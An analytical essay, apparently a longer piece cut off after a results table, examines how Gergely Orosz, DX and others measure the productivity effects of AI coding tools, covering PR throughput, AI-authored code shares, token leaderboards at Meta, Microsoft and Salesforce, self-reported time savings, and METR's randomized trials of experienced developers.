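# Gergely Orosz on measuring the productivity effects of AI coding tools

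## Who Orosz and Tacho are, and how they define productivity

Gergely Orosz publishes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter and podcast about how technology companies build software. He was previously an engineer and engineering manager at companies including Uber and Microsoft. He started a blog in 2015 and the paid newsletter in 2021, according to AI Engineer's *Software engineering media and professional education*. He now has more than a million subscribers. Since 2023 he has written repeatedly about how companies measure developers' productivity. AI coding tools, which write or change code on a developer's instructions, have made that question more pressing because companies want to know what they are getting for their money.

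Orosz draws on surveys of his readers, conversations with people in the industry, and research by guest specialists who have data he could not collect himself. Orosz and Tacho open *How tech companies measure the impact of AI on software development* with a finding from his 2025 survey that 85% of software engineers used AI tools at work. In *The Future of Software Engineering with AI*, Orosz (2026) reports that around 20 engineering leaders told him their teams were getting smaller. His most important guest on AI tools has been Laura Tacho, formerly chief technology officer (CTO) of DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity. Newsletter readers and conference speakers probably follow new tools more closely than the average developer does, so his surveys and conversations may reflect changes that have not yet reached the rest of the industry.

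### From effort to business impact

Orosz's thinking on measurement goes back to a 2023 dispute with McKinsey. In *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, the consultancy proposed four measures to add to those the industry already used: how developers split their time between writing code and releasing it, a survey score compared with other companies, an analysis of each person's contribution to the team's task list, and a score for individual skills. Orosz wrote a two-part reply with Kent Beck, the creator of Extreme Programming, a method of building software in small, constantly tested steps.

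The reply describes software work as a chain of four stages. Suppose new customers of a startup keep getting stuck while they set up their accounts. The team's effort is planning a better set-up flow and writing the code. The output is the design document, the code and the new feature. If fewer customers then get stuck, that change in their behavior is the outcome. The business impact is the revenue, referrals and feedback the company gets as a result. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee the next, since a team can work hard and ship nothing, or ship a feature that customers ignore.

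In *Measuring developer productivity?*, Orosz and Beck argue that earlier stages are easier to measure, but measuring them is more likely to do harm. A pull request (PR) is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared codebase. PRs are easy to count because the system that stores the code logs each one with a name and date. Finding out whether customers get stuck less often takes weeks of watching them. Profit is even harder to measure because, although everyone in the company agrees that it matters, nobody can work out how much each person contributed to it.

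Counting PRs does harm because developers can game the count. A developer can split one PR into three in a few minutes without customers noticing any difference. Orosz heard from engineers at Uber that some managers had set monthly targets for "diffs", another word for PRs, and that people met them easily by making each one smaller. The number of lines of code barely changed, but the automated testing systems had far more changes to test, so they cost more to run. McKinsey had warned of this trick in its own article, but Orosz and Beck complained that nearly all of its new measures still tracked effort or output.

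Their own stories suggest that the stage is only part of the explanation. At Facebook, Beck saw a useful survey of developer sentiment reduced to a single score, which was then used in performance reviews. Eventually managers were offering good ratings in exchange for high scores. In the second part of the reply, Beck and Orosz describe a salesperson who held back deals until the end of each quarter to be sure of making quota, and a recruiter who persuaded every candidate to sign, apparently by promising bonuses ten times too large. Closed deals and signed candidates come late in the chain, but people still gamed them. Measuring an early stage makes gaming easier, but in all these cases people had a reason to do it because a reward was tied to the number.

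Beck concluded, under his name alone, that measuring developer productivity is "not possible". He and Orosz jointly recommended measuring whether a team delivered the business impact it had committed to, and whether it delivered at least one customer-facing thing per week. They called the weekly delivery an "output", so even these critics counted output, though only for a whole team and only where a customer could see it.

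### DX and its two frameworks

Some readers objected that the reply offered no blueprint. Orosz answered that he had left it out on purpose, since the right measure depends on the company, but the gap bothered him. So in 2024 he turned to Abi Noda, the chief executive of DX, and together they wrote *Measuring Developer Productivity*, a survey of what 17 technology companies track. According to her author biography, Tacho had led teams at CloudBees, Aula Education and Nova Credit before joining DX, and had been advising companies on productivity since 2021. By February 2026 she had left her post as DX's CTO, and the software company Atlassian had bought DX.

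DX published its general framework, the Core 4, at the end of 2024. It merges three earlier sets of measures and has four parts: speed, effectiveness, quality and impact. *Measuring AI code assistants and agents* (Noda and Tacho, 2025) presented the AI Measurement Framework, which has three parts: utilization, impact and cost. Their order matches how companies tend to adopt the tools. Companies first get developers to use them, then look for a change in the work, then consider the cost. The impact part includes the Core 4 metrics, so a company can compare its figures from before and after AI.

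The table gives one metric for each part. Its last column applies the definitions from the 2023 reply. Orosz and Beck themselves classified only one of these metrics, change failure rate, which they included in a group that they said measured outcomes or impact.

| Framework | Part | Example metric | Stage in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Measurement Framework | Utilization | Developers using AI tools daily or weekly | Effort |
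| AI Measurement Framework | Impact | Hours saved per developer per week | Effort |
| AI Measurement Framework | Cost | AI spending per developer | Outside the chain (a cost) |
| Core 4 | Speed | PR throughput | Output |
| Core 4 | Effectiveness | Developer Experience Index, a survey score for friction in daily work | Effort |
| Core 4 | Quality | Change failure rate | Outcome |
| Core 4 | Impact | Share of time spent on new capabilities | Effort |

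The word "impact" can be misleading here because the two frameworks use it differently. The Core 4's key metric for impact is the share of developers' time spent on new capabilities, which can be high even if nobody wants the new features. In the AI framework, impact covers time saved, developer satisfaction and the Core 4 metrics. Only secondary metrics, such as revenue per engineer, capture business impact in Orosz and Beck's sense.

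For the cost part, Noda and Tacho define the net time gain per developer as time savings minus AI spending. This subtracts money from hours, so the company first has to put a price on an hour. If a developer saves two hours a week with $50 worth of AI, the company gains $150 when an hour is worth $100 and loses $10 when it is worth $20.

PR throughput, one of the two most important metrics for judging AI tools, is the number of pull requests merged per developer in a given period, usually a week. DX either takes the count from the code-storage system, leaving out PRs by bots, or asks developers for their weekly average over the past 90 days. AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, make it less clear which PRs to count. Noda and Tacho advise companies to credit a team with the PRs that agents write under its direction, so a company's figure can depend on whether its software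 classifies agents as bots.

Change failure rate is the share of released changes that cause an outage or have to be fixed or withdrawn. It comes from DORA, a long-running research program on software delivery. Companies differ on which failures they count. Lattice divides all the incidents in its alerting system by the number of releases, while Amplitude counts only the highest-priority incidents. DX's software can also use the share of PRs that fix bugs instead, which is a different quantity because a bug fixed today may be years old.

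### The argument over counting pull requests

DX thus built its measure of speed on the kind of count that Orosz and Beck had warned about. They did not object to an engineer privately aiming to merge one PR a day, because the habit leads to small changes that colleagues can review quickly. But if a manager judged the engineer by that number, they wrote, "It would be a disaster". An engineer who learns a new programming language to help a struggling team will merge fewer PRs for a while but do more good. Both men still had some part in the Core 4. DX thanks them for their contributions in an early version of the paper, but the current web version names neither.

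DX accepts much of the criticism. It sets three conditions for using PR throughput: pair it with counterbalancing metrics, attach no targets or rewards to it, and explain it properly to developers. It also tells companies never to use it to measure individuals. Tacho makes the same argument about AI, writing that no single metric in the framework is good enough alone, least of all the percentage of code that AI generates. Companies usually pair PR throughput with change failure rate, which should rise if a team merges more because it tests less. Almost all of the 18 companies Tacho interviewed in 2025 track both.

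Beck, whom DX paid for the interview, put his doubts to Noda directly in *Developer Productivity Metrics*. He began with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to push it up. Noda agreed without reservation and said that DX builds the ban on individual counts into its product. He also admitted that a customer can ignore the balancing metrics and look only at speed. Beck thought it would be "malpractice" to sell the dashboard without teaching people how to read it. Much of DX's answer therefore depends on its customers' restraint.

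A team can also improve both metrics by splitting its PRs, without changing the software. Take the team with four bad releases out of 40, and suppose it releases each PR separately. If it cuts every PR in half and changes nothing else, it makes 80 releases and the same four faults reach customers, so PR throughput doubles and the failure rate drops from 10% to 5%. Some of the gain may be real, because smaller changes have benefits in review, but these two metrics can't show how much. DX has announced a version of PR throughput in which AI weights each PR by its complexity, which might fix this problem if the weights are sound.

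PR throughput can still be useful for judging AI tools. A company that compares whole teams before and after a rollout, without tying bonuses to the results, avoids most of what Orosz and Beck feared. But the stakes seldom stay that low. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2026 talk, Orosz said that Salesforce employees can look up how much their colleagues spend on AI, and that managers at Meta had described AI usage as one input to performance evaluations.

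### What Orosz stands to gain

Orosz was an investor in DX while he published its research. In the 2024 article with Noda he called himself "an investor and advisor to DX". In the 2025 article with Tacho he disclosed the investment again, and added that DX had not paid for the piece and that he had approached her. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Ethics Statement* he says that he takes no payment for coverage and that his typical investments were between $5,000 and $15,000. After Atlassian bought DX, he moved it to the "Exited" list in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Investing and Advising*, under a note that investors receive returns in such cases. He gives no figure for DX on either page. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Past podcast sponsors* also lists DX, though he says that sponsors have no influence on episodes.

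Orosz's stake in DX gave him a reason to favor its way of measuring productivity. It gave him much less reason to exaggerate what AI does for developers, because DX can sell measurement whether the tools work or not. Some of his other investments give him a more direct reason to exaggerate. He says he stopped taking on investments in 2022, but his active ones include Entire, which builds developer tools for AI agents and which he described in February 2026 as a new startup. Tacho had a closer interest in DX than he did, because she worked there. DX's product gathers the metrics she recommends, and almost all the companies in the 2025 article use it.

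Orosz uses AI coding tools himself. In January, Orosz (2026) predicted in *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* that AI would become good enough that year to write 90% or more of the code for many developers and teams, most likely at startups and on new projects with no existing code to understand. He had been skeptical of such forecasts until the winter break, when he used the latest models to add a few hundred lines of code to his own live systems, some of it from his phone, and stopped writing code by hand. He noted that the phone work was low-risk and that automated tests covered the business logic. At his San Francisco conference a few weeks later, he met only one engineer who still wrote most code by hand, and AI already produced between a third and a half of that engineer's work. But his prediction is about the AI-authored share, the percentage of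 code that an AI tool wrote, which describes output and could reach 90% at a company whose customers notice no difference.

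## Vendor statistics and counts of code and tokens

Many of the best-known figures on AI coding tools come from the companies that sell the tools. In 2023 GitHub, which makes the AI coding assistant Copilot, hired a research agency to survey 500 US developers at organizations with 1,000 or more people, and 92% said they used AI coding tools at work. Orosz asked GitHub for details missing from the published version and learned that all the respondents worked full-time, none managed other people, and only 4% specialized in mobile apps.

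In *An explosion in software engineers using AI coding tools*, Orosz largely accepted the 92% figure. Nearly every developer he knew had at least tried an AI coding tool. He had thought this was particular to his own circle, but the survey convinced him that the tools had spread much further.

Orosz was more critical of how GitHub used the rest of the data. GitHub wrote that developers wanted collaboration to be a top metric in performance reviews. Orosz looked for questions that let him compare what developers wanted with what their employers already did. In the survey, 35% wanted their company to assess collaboration and communication, and 33% said it already did. If all 500 people answered both questions, the gap is about ten people. GitHub had not released the full results, and Orosz complained that "it feels like they are cherry-picking".

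Orosz could have questioned the 92% figure more closely. He reports it without saying how often developers used the tools, so someone who tried Copilot occasionally may count the same as someone who kept it on all day.

### What counts as using AI

In DX's data, the share of developers who use AI depends heavily on whether use is counted monthly, weekly or daily. At Orosz's San Francisco conference in February 2026, Tacho presented figures on 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies. According to ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* (2026), 92.6% of them used an AI coding assistant at least once a month and roughly 75% at least once a week. An attendee's notes, *The Pragmatic Summit 2026* (2026), give the daily rate as 44.1%. Orosz led with the monthly rate in his write-up of the talk.

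GitHub's 92% and DX's 92.6% are almost the same, although they are three years apart and the tools went from suggesting the next few lines to carrying out whole tasks in that time. The two samples differ, but the likelier explanation is that a rate with such a low threshold gets close to its ceiling early and can then rise little further.

DX takes its usage rates from the logs of tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, which avoids relying on memory but misses anyone using a personal account. In *AI-assisted engineering*, DX's report for the first quarter, deputy CTO Justin Reock (2026) classed 7.3% of developers as non-users or as having no data. Yet developers without usage data said AI wrote 22% of the code they merged. A company that treats these developers as its non-AI comparison group is partly comparing AI users with other AI users. By the second quarter the logged usage rate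 had reached 95%, and DX stopped comparing users with non-users because it had no real control group left.

### AI-authored share and acceptance rate

The share of code written by AI seems to show how much AI does for each user, which a usage rate leaves out. By 2025, headlines widely reported that AI wrote 25% of Google's code or 30% of Microsoft's. In DX's *How 18 companies measure AI's impact in engineering*, Tacho didn't dispute either figure but called them "incomplete", because they don't show whether a company's software is any better or reaches customers any sooner.

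Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines a week, 700 written by hand and 300 by AI, so the AI-authored share is 30%. If the AI tool then starts writing the same features in a wordier style and needs 900 lines for them, the share rises to 56%, though customers get the same features as before. The share can also fall when AI saves time. A developer might use AI to find a bug in ten minutes instead of a day, then type the one-line fix by hand, which would lower the share slightly.

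DX counts code as AI-authored if AI generated it and the developer merged it without major rewriting. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) explains that DX got the share of AI-authored code by asking developers each quarter how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. In April 2026, Reock thought the latest rise was smaller than expected, given how much the models had improved over the winter. Three months later, Reock reported in *State of AI Impact in Engineering* that the share had passed half. The July report's figures for earlier quarters don't match the ones DX had published before.

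| Quarter | AI-authored share as DX first published it | Share in DX's July 2026 series |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 22% | 24% |
| Q1 2026 | 27.4% | 34% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.7% | 52% |

DX may have changed how it measures the share of AI-written code. In April, Reock announced a new measure that would track this code automatically, and the July report lists the share under neither its survey metrics nor its system metrics. The increase from 27.4% to 52.7% in one quarter may therefore combine a real rise with a new way of counting. But the share also more than doubled over two quarters within the July series, so if DX calculated that series consistently, most of the rise is real.

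The survey answers were rough. In the first quarter, daily AI users put the share of their merged code written by AI at 30.8%, and monthly users put it at 24.5%. That gap is strangely small, because someone who opens an AI tool once a month seems unlikely to have it write a quarter of their merged code. Some monthly users probably had personal accounts that DX couldn't see, and some were probably guessing.

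DX (2025) presented its figure, then 22%, as a "reality check" on vendors' marketing. That figure is now about twice Google's and Microsoft's, and Tacho's objection also applies to it. Reock and his colleague Brian Houck seem to agree. In DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), they discuss how AI now writes the majority of code and conclude that this alone is not enough to tell whether customers are getting more value.

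Acceptance rate, the percentage of an AI tool's code suggestions that developers accept, is an older metric that has held up less well. Tacho told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that it was useful early on, when nobody knew whether the tools solved real problems. If developers rejected nearly everything, the tool probably wasn't much good. She thought the rate mattered less once the tools had proved useful. Some companies, including T-Mobile, still track it, but increasingly as a sign of whether developers like the tool.

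The acceptance rate was never a good measure of productivity, since a developer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. Agents have weakened it further, because the rate is only meaningful if a person looks at the code and decides whether to accept it. In Cursor's 2026 data, the share of developers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in about a month.

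### Lines of code at Cursor

In spring 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a report based on two years of usage data. The median user generated about 700 lines of code a week with the tool, the 90th-percentile user about 9,000, and users in the top 1% 30,000 to 40,000 each. In his news column, *The Pulse*, Orosz calculated that one of these top users generates as much code as about 45 median developers. The report's figures give a range of 43 to 57, so his estimate is near the low end.

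Producing 45 times as much code does not mean doing 45 times as much work. A developer who produced 35,000 lines in a 40-hour week would have to get through almost 15 lines a minute to read them all once. Orosz raised several questions that can't be answered from Cursor's data. He asked whether these users were mostly starting new projects, avoiding ready-made libraries, or just trying to climb a company leaderboard. He also wondered whether they produced 45 times as many bugs and whether their software added much business value.

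The median can also mislead, because it covers only code generated with Cursor. A developer who writes mostly by hand or with a rival tool will look unproductive. The median also counts code that may never be merged. In June 2026, other developers or systems merged only 59% to 67% of the PRs opened by Cursor's cloud agents, depending on the length of the conversation with the agent.

Orosz did comment on Cursor's incentives when discussing a different part of the report, which compared the cost per request of different AI models. Cursor's own model, Composer, was nearly ten times cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Orosz pointed out that Cursor wants Composer to look cheap. He noticed that the gap shrinks to about five times when measured by cost per accepted line, because developers accept more of what the expensive models write. He also asked why Google's Gemini models were missing, and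 Cursor told him that hardly any of its customers used them.

He could have said the same of the line counts, since Cursor benefits if heavy use looks like high productivity. Cursor (2026) publishes a "productivity index" with two parts, AI edits per developer and median PR size. The edits nearly tripled from the first week of January and PR size more than doubled, and Cursor presents this as evidence that developers are shipping more. DX, which doesn't sell the tools behind the increase, saw much the same change, with average PR size growing from 42 to 72 lines. Reock called the trend "an immediate cause for concern" because larger PRs are harder to review and to undo.

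### How Uber's PR count became a productivity claim

Companies that buy the tools can also read too much into a count. Uber's developer platform team defined "power users" as engineers who used AI agents on at least 20 days a month, and found that they produced 52% more PRs than engineers who used AI less. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down*, called this useful data but only "one piece of information". The data did not cover the quality of the PRs or business results.

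After the finding reached Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, he said on the *Diary of a CEO* podcast that about 30% of Uber's engineers were using AI at a "completely accelerated pace", and that it was "changing their productivity in a way that I've never ever seen before". He added that in perhaps five years he might buy agents and chips instead of adding engineers. Orosz objected to inferring higher productivity from more PRs. In his and Beck's four-stage chain, PRs are an output, and Khosrowshahi had treated them as business impact.

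Orosz doesn't raise an earlier problem, which is a selection effect: power users already differed from the engineers they are compared with. Most months have only 20 to 23 working days, so an engineer has to use agents on practically all of them to count as a power user. Anyone who takes a week's vacation doesn't qualify, and neither does a senior engineer who spends two days a week in design meetings. Those people would merge fewer PRs with or without AI.

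DX's figures suggest that the distortion is large. In its first-quarter report, daily AI users merged a median of 2.4 PRs a week, 50% more than the 1.6 merged by monthly users. That gap is very close to Uber's. But PR throughput rose by only 10% to 15% when DX tracked it over more than a year of growing AI use. If AI caused most of the gap between heavy and light users, throughput should probably have risen more as light users became heavy ones.

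Even if AI caused the whole gap at Uber, the effect on the company would be modest. If Khosrowshahi's 30% are the same engineers as the platform team's power users, and AI leads them to produce 52% more PRs than they otherwise would, the company would produce about 16% more PRs. That increase would be valuable, but far too small to be a reason to stop hiring.

Uber has since moved from counting PRs to tracking how many features it ships per engineer. Abhishek Tibrewal of Uber told a DX event that "PRs measure activity, features measure value". The feature count is harder to inflate than a PR count, though it is still a measure of output.

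### Token counts as targets

A token is the unit of text that an AI model reads or writes, and vendors usually bill by the token. Some large companies began ranking employees by how many tokens they used, and employees responded by using more than they needed, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". Orosz described the habit in *The Pulse* in spring 2026, after the news site The Information reported on a leaderboard at Meta. An employee had built the leaderboard from company data, and it gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". It covered more than 85,000 people, who together had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million each.

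Orosz put the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and guessed that Meta actually paid over $100 million. The higher figure is probably too high even at list prices. It works out to $15 per million tokens, halfway between Anthropic's prices for Opus 4.7 input ($5) and output ($25), which assumes equal amounts of each. Cursor's data shows about nine times as much input as output. With that mix, the price would be $7 per million tokens and the total about $420 million, and reusing previously processed input would lower it further.

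That ratio is also a reason to distrust the ranking. Most of the tokens counted are text the tool reads, so an engineer working in a huge old codebase will outrank one who makes the same change in a small, tidy codebase.

Engineers at Meta told Orosz that people near the top of the board were producing throwaway work, and that anyone could see this in their prompt logs. Meta took the board down within about a day of The Information's story. One long-serving engineer had a theory that Meta had wanted the usage all along, because records of real work would help it train its next coding model. If so, the board achieved its purpose, which was unrelated to measuring productivity.

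Microsoft has had a similar leaderboard since January 2026. Its top five included some of the company's most senior engineers, who had generally written little code in the past, and its top 20 included vice presidents who spend most of the day in meetings. A newer engineer told Orosz about inflating their token count, which slowed their work, out of fear of looking like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI tool questions that the documentation already answered, and got the answers ten times more slowly. They also had it prototype features that nobody intended to build and gave it tasks that would have been much faster by hand.

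Salesforce expected employees to spend at least $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, which Orosz took to be monthly amounts. A small program on their Macs showed each person's spending next to these minimums and updated every 15 minutes. There were also upper limits, but engineers could pass them by pressing a button. Some developers met the minimums by asking the tools for products unrelated to their jobs. Others looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average, which pushes the average up.

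In Meta's performance reviews, managers interpreted token use according to what they already thought of an engineer. One manager told Orosz that token use was neither good nor bad by itself, but that low use made an engineer with little impact look like a blatant low performer, and high use made a strong engineer look innovative.

Orosz compares this to the days when companies judged programmers by lines of code. Developers could inflate that count with boilerplate, and the best ones often solved hard problems with very little code. The comparison holds, but counting tokens is worse because every wasted token adds to the bill, while padding a program with useless lines was almost free.

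In *Software Engineering + AI* (Orosz and swyx, 2026), a conference conversation, swyx, who founded the AI Engineer conference, asked whether pushing engineers to use AI tools might be worthwhile despite the waste. Orosz recalled a leader at a Dutch e-commerce company who had bought AI subscriptions for engineers, only to find that the engineers hardly used them. Executives could also see Anthropic writing more and more of its code with AI while its revenue soared. Orosz warned against treating that as cause and effect, but he understood why executives would rather force people to use the tools than risk standing still.

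A week after the tokenmaxxing piece, Orosz published a follow-up in *The Pulse* based on conversations with people at 15 companies. Two engineers told him that their employers' token spending had risen about tenfold in six months, and the founder of a small startup reported a rise from $200 to $3,000 per developer per month. Around half the companies had decided to let spending rise and were only now starting to measure what they got for it. That is late, because a company that didn't record its delivery figures before the rollout may have nothing to compare its current figures with. A few companies already saw a return. A manager at a healthcare company of about 500 people wanted developers to spend more because the same team was now handling more than ten times the previous year's traffic.

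### Why tracking usage worked at Shopify

In 2025 Shopify, which makes software for online stores, built the first token leaderboard Orosz knows of, and he thinks it worked well. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, used the ranking to decide whom to talk to. If someone had spent $1,000 in a month, he wanted to find out what they were building. An engineer who had wasted the money would have been embarrassed to explain it, which deters waste better than a rule would. Thawar has also learned more from looking at who has the highest cost per token than at who spends the most overall, because those people tend to be doing unusually deep work.

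Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people wouldn't compete on it. It also added a circuit breaker that cuts off a person's access if their spending spikes within a day. If the spike was deliberate, the engineer can renew access. If an agent was running out of control, the cutoff saves Shopify some money. A few of these cases also exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure.

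The evidence for this success is mostly Thawar's own account, and neither he nor Orosz gives any figures for what Shopify delivered as a result. It supports only the claim that the dashboard got developers to try the tools and caught some expensive mistakes. Orosz also links the dashboard's success to its timing. In 2025 the tools were weaker, and many developers needed a push to try them. A company where 95% of developers already use AI has much less to gain from pushing.

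## Self-reported time savings and controlled trials

Thawar could see from Shopify's usage data which engineers relied heavily on AI, but not whether they finished their work sooner. Many companies try to find out by asking developers how much time the tools save them.

### How four hours a week becomes 10%

DX asks developers to estimate how many hours a week AI coding assistants save them, then averages the answers. Individual answers can differ widely from the average. In her February 2026 keynote, Tacho put the average at about four hours. Orosz noted in his write-up that this was self-reported.

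ShiftMag reported the four hours alongside a productivity gain of about 10%, but didn't explain how the 10% was calculated. The simplest calculation is to divide four hours by a 40-hour week. This treats a guess about time saved as a measure of output, which works only if developers spend the saved hours on equally useful work. If they spend those hours in extra meetings instead, they produce no more than before.

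The hours are also hard to estimate. Developers know roughly how long they worked last week, but they have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI. Survey results vary widely. Atlassian (2025) surveyed 3,500 developers and managers and reported that 68% of developers saved more than ten hours a week. Even if the others saved nothing, the average would be at least 6.8 hours, nearly twice the 3.6 hours that DX reported for the last quarter of 2025. Atlassian asked about AI's effect on the whole working week and DX only about coding assistants, which may explain part of the gap.

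According to ShiftMag, the savings had leveled off, since developers had already reported about four hours in the second quarter of 2025. DX (2026) gave 3.9 hours for the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter of 2026, DX published three different figures. *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), DX's newsletter summary, gives four to six hours for AI users. The full report gives an average of over six hours, while the announcement by DX (2026) limits the six hours to heavy users. The plateau ended abruptly if the average rose from 3.9 to over six hours, but the average may hardly have moved if only heavy users save that much.

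The plateau may also come partly from how people answer. In DX's *The AI efficiency plateau* (2026), which followed individual developers for a year, 66% of those who reached the top band of six or more hours saved later reported less. DX suggests that people get used to AI and start comparing this quarter with the last one instead of with the time before AI. The reported saving would then shrink while the real one stayed the same. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because a lower guess usually follows an unusually high one.

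### DX's other 10%

A month after the keynote, DX's *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x* (2026) gave another figure of about 10%, based on PR counts. Between November 2024 and February 2026, AI use at the companies DX studied rose by an average of 65%, and PR throughput rose by 9.97%. DX left out teams that set PR targets for individual engineers. daily.dev, which summarizes articles for developers, gives the sample as 40 companies, but DX's article describes it as "a random sample out of 400 companies".

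Reock (2026) soon updated *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, lowering the increase to 7.76% but keeping the headline. DX published the full study, *AI productivity gains*, in April. The median gain was just under 8% and the mean about 11%, among companies with more than 100 engineers where over 75% of developers used AI each month. Noda said on stage that most companies gained 10% to 15%, which can't be right if half of them gained less than 8%. The written summary's range of 5% to 15% is more plausible.

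The two 10% figures do not confirm each other. Developers who report saving four hours are comparing their week with an imagined week without AI. The PR study compares early 2026 with late 2024, when many developers already had AI tools, so it misses the earlier effects of those tools. It also includes the effects of everything else that changed at these companies over those 16 months. Noda acknowledged that it is hard to separate AI's effect from other causes.

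Noda's customers had been asking him why the time savings in their surveys didn't show up in their output. He suggested that developers spend only about 14% of their time coding, a figure from Brian Houck's research at Microsoft. If they divide the saved time among their activities in the usual proportions, only 14% of it goes back into coding. Even so, output should rise by about 10%, because 14% of a 40-hour week is 5.6 hours of coding, and 14% of the four saved hours adds another 34 minutes.

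Houck also told Noda that developers now produce about 40% more PRs per hour of hands-on coding, which allows a rough check on the survey answers. If they code for 5.6 hours a week, the same PRs would once have taken 7.8 hours, so they save a little over two hours. The other two hours in DX's average may come from work besides coding, or developers may be overestimating the time they save.

### Why Booking.com stopped relying on hours saved

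In DX's *Driving enterprise-wide AI tool adoption*, Bruno Passos, who leads developer-experience products at Booking.com, told Tacho how the company had tried to use this metric. Booking.com, which has more than 3,000 developers, started with an AI assistant from Sourcegraph at the end of 2023, and Sourcegraph proposed measuring success by hours saved. The number came only from a survey, which few developers answered because only about a tenth of them used the tool. Passos said the company "couldn't make business decisions with hours saved."

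Working with DX, Booking.com turned to measures of speed, quality and its progress in rewriting old code. Developers who often used AI created 30% more merge requests (PRs), but these were 70% smaller. Taken literally, these figures mean they submitted about 60% less code in total. Booking.com didn't yet know whether the smaller changes made its software better or its developers more efficient.

### METR's 2025 trial

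METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, compared work done with AI to work actually done without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real bug fixes and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

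The tasks took 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers forecast that they would need 76 minutes with it, but they needed 119. After the study, they still believed AI had saved them time, estimating that they had needed 80 minutes. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine-learning specialists 62.

Becker and colleagues found a 19% slowdown after adjusting for developers' forecasts of how long each task would take. A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by those forecasts, which developers made before the assignment.

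METR's result also depends on self-reports, because the developers recorded their own working times, but METR could check many of these against screen recordings. For the tasks that were recorded, the slowdown was 25% using the recordings and 24% using the developers' own times. The developers knew how long their work had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which DX's respondents also have to estimate when they report time saved. The trial shows that experienced people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, though it can't show that DX's respondents make an error of the same size.

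These developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, but Becker and colleagues think the developers kept using it partly because they believed it was helping. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They lost more time on tasks they knew well, where AI had less to offer. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have saved a lot of time even in early 2025.

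### How Orosz explained the slowdown

Orosz, in *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, reported the main result correctly but got details of the experiment wrong. He wrote that the developers fixed 136 issues, but that number counts only the tasks done with AI; they did another 110 without it. He also wrote that some developers had AI and others did not, when every developer did both kinds of task. The second mistake matters because if METR had split 16 people into two groups, a few unusually fast developers in one group could have produced the whole difference.

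Orosz thought that a learning curve might explain the slowdown. He quoted the software engineer Simon Willison, whose intuition was that developers get slower while they learn to fit AI into their existing workflow. Orosz pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was 38% faster with AI, though he added that a sample of one isn't very representative. He also wrote that 44% of the developers had never used Cursor. The figure in the paper is 56%, so his mistake made his argument look weaker than it was.

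Becker and colleagues looked for a learning effect and mostly didn't find one. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and the slowdown remained when the researchers excluded each person's first eight tasks with AI. There was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. A benefit could still appear later, but that one developer is the only evidence for it. His advantage might come from having become slower without AI, since METR compared his AI tasks with his own tasks done by hand.

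The developer, Quentin Anthony, gave an explanation that depends less on hours of practice. If he is right, he saved time mainly by knowing when not to use AI. He said he used it only for work he knew it could handle, such as writing tests or understanding unfamiliar code. He avoided it for low-level GPU code and set strict time limits when trying it on something new.

Orosz found further support for the learning curve in his own survey of about 200 engineers, where those who had used AI tools for less than six months were more likely to view them negatively. But he also reported that many people had tried the tools, been disappointed and given up. Those people never become long-term users, so long-term users would look more satisfied even if nobody's skill improved. Orosz's 2026 survey had more than 900 responses, which reduces random error, but it too relies on the impressions of readers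 who chose to answer. The larger sample doesn't correct for who answers or for what they misjudge.

Orosz also wondered whether experienced developers without AI might outperform most others because they never have to break their concentration. He does his best work "in the zone", concentrating on one problem, but he can't stay there while an AI tool generates code. He has to do something else while he waits, and getting back into the problem takes time.

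METR didn't test this explanation. The screen recordings show developers spending about 4% of their time waiting for AI, or roughly five minutes of a 119-minute task. That is too little to explain a 19-minute loss, so most of the loss would have to come from lost concentration after each wait, which the recordings can't measure. Developers were also idle somewhat more often when they could use AI, which fits Orosz's idea but could also be due to boredom. An experiment could test the idea by giving people the same AI tool with short and long delays.

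### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025, METR started another trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The table converts the results to minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. The last column shows the confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation.

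| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Minutes with AI | Interval in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | -18% | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Late 2025, new developers | -4% | 96 | 85 to 109 |

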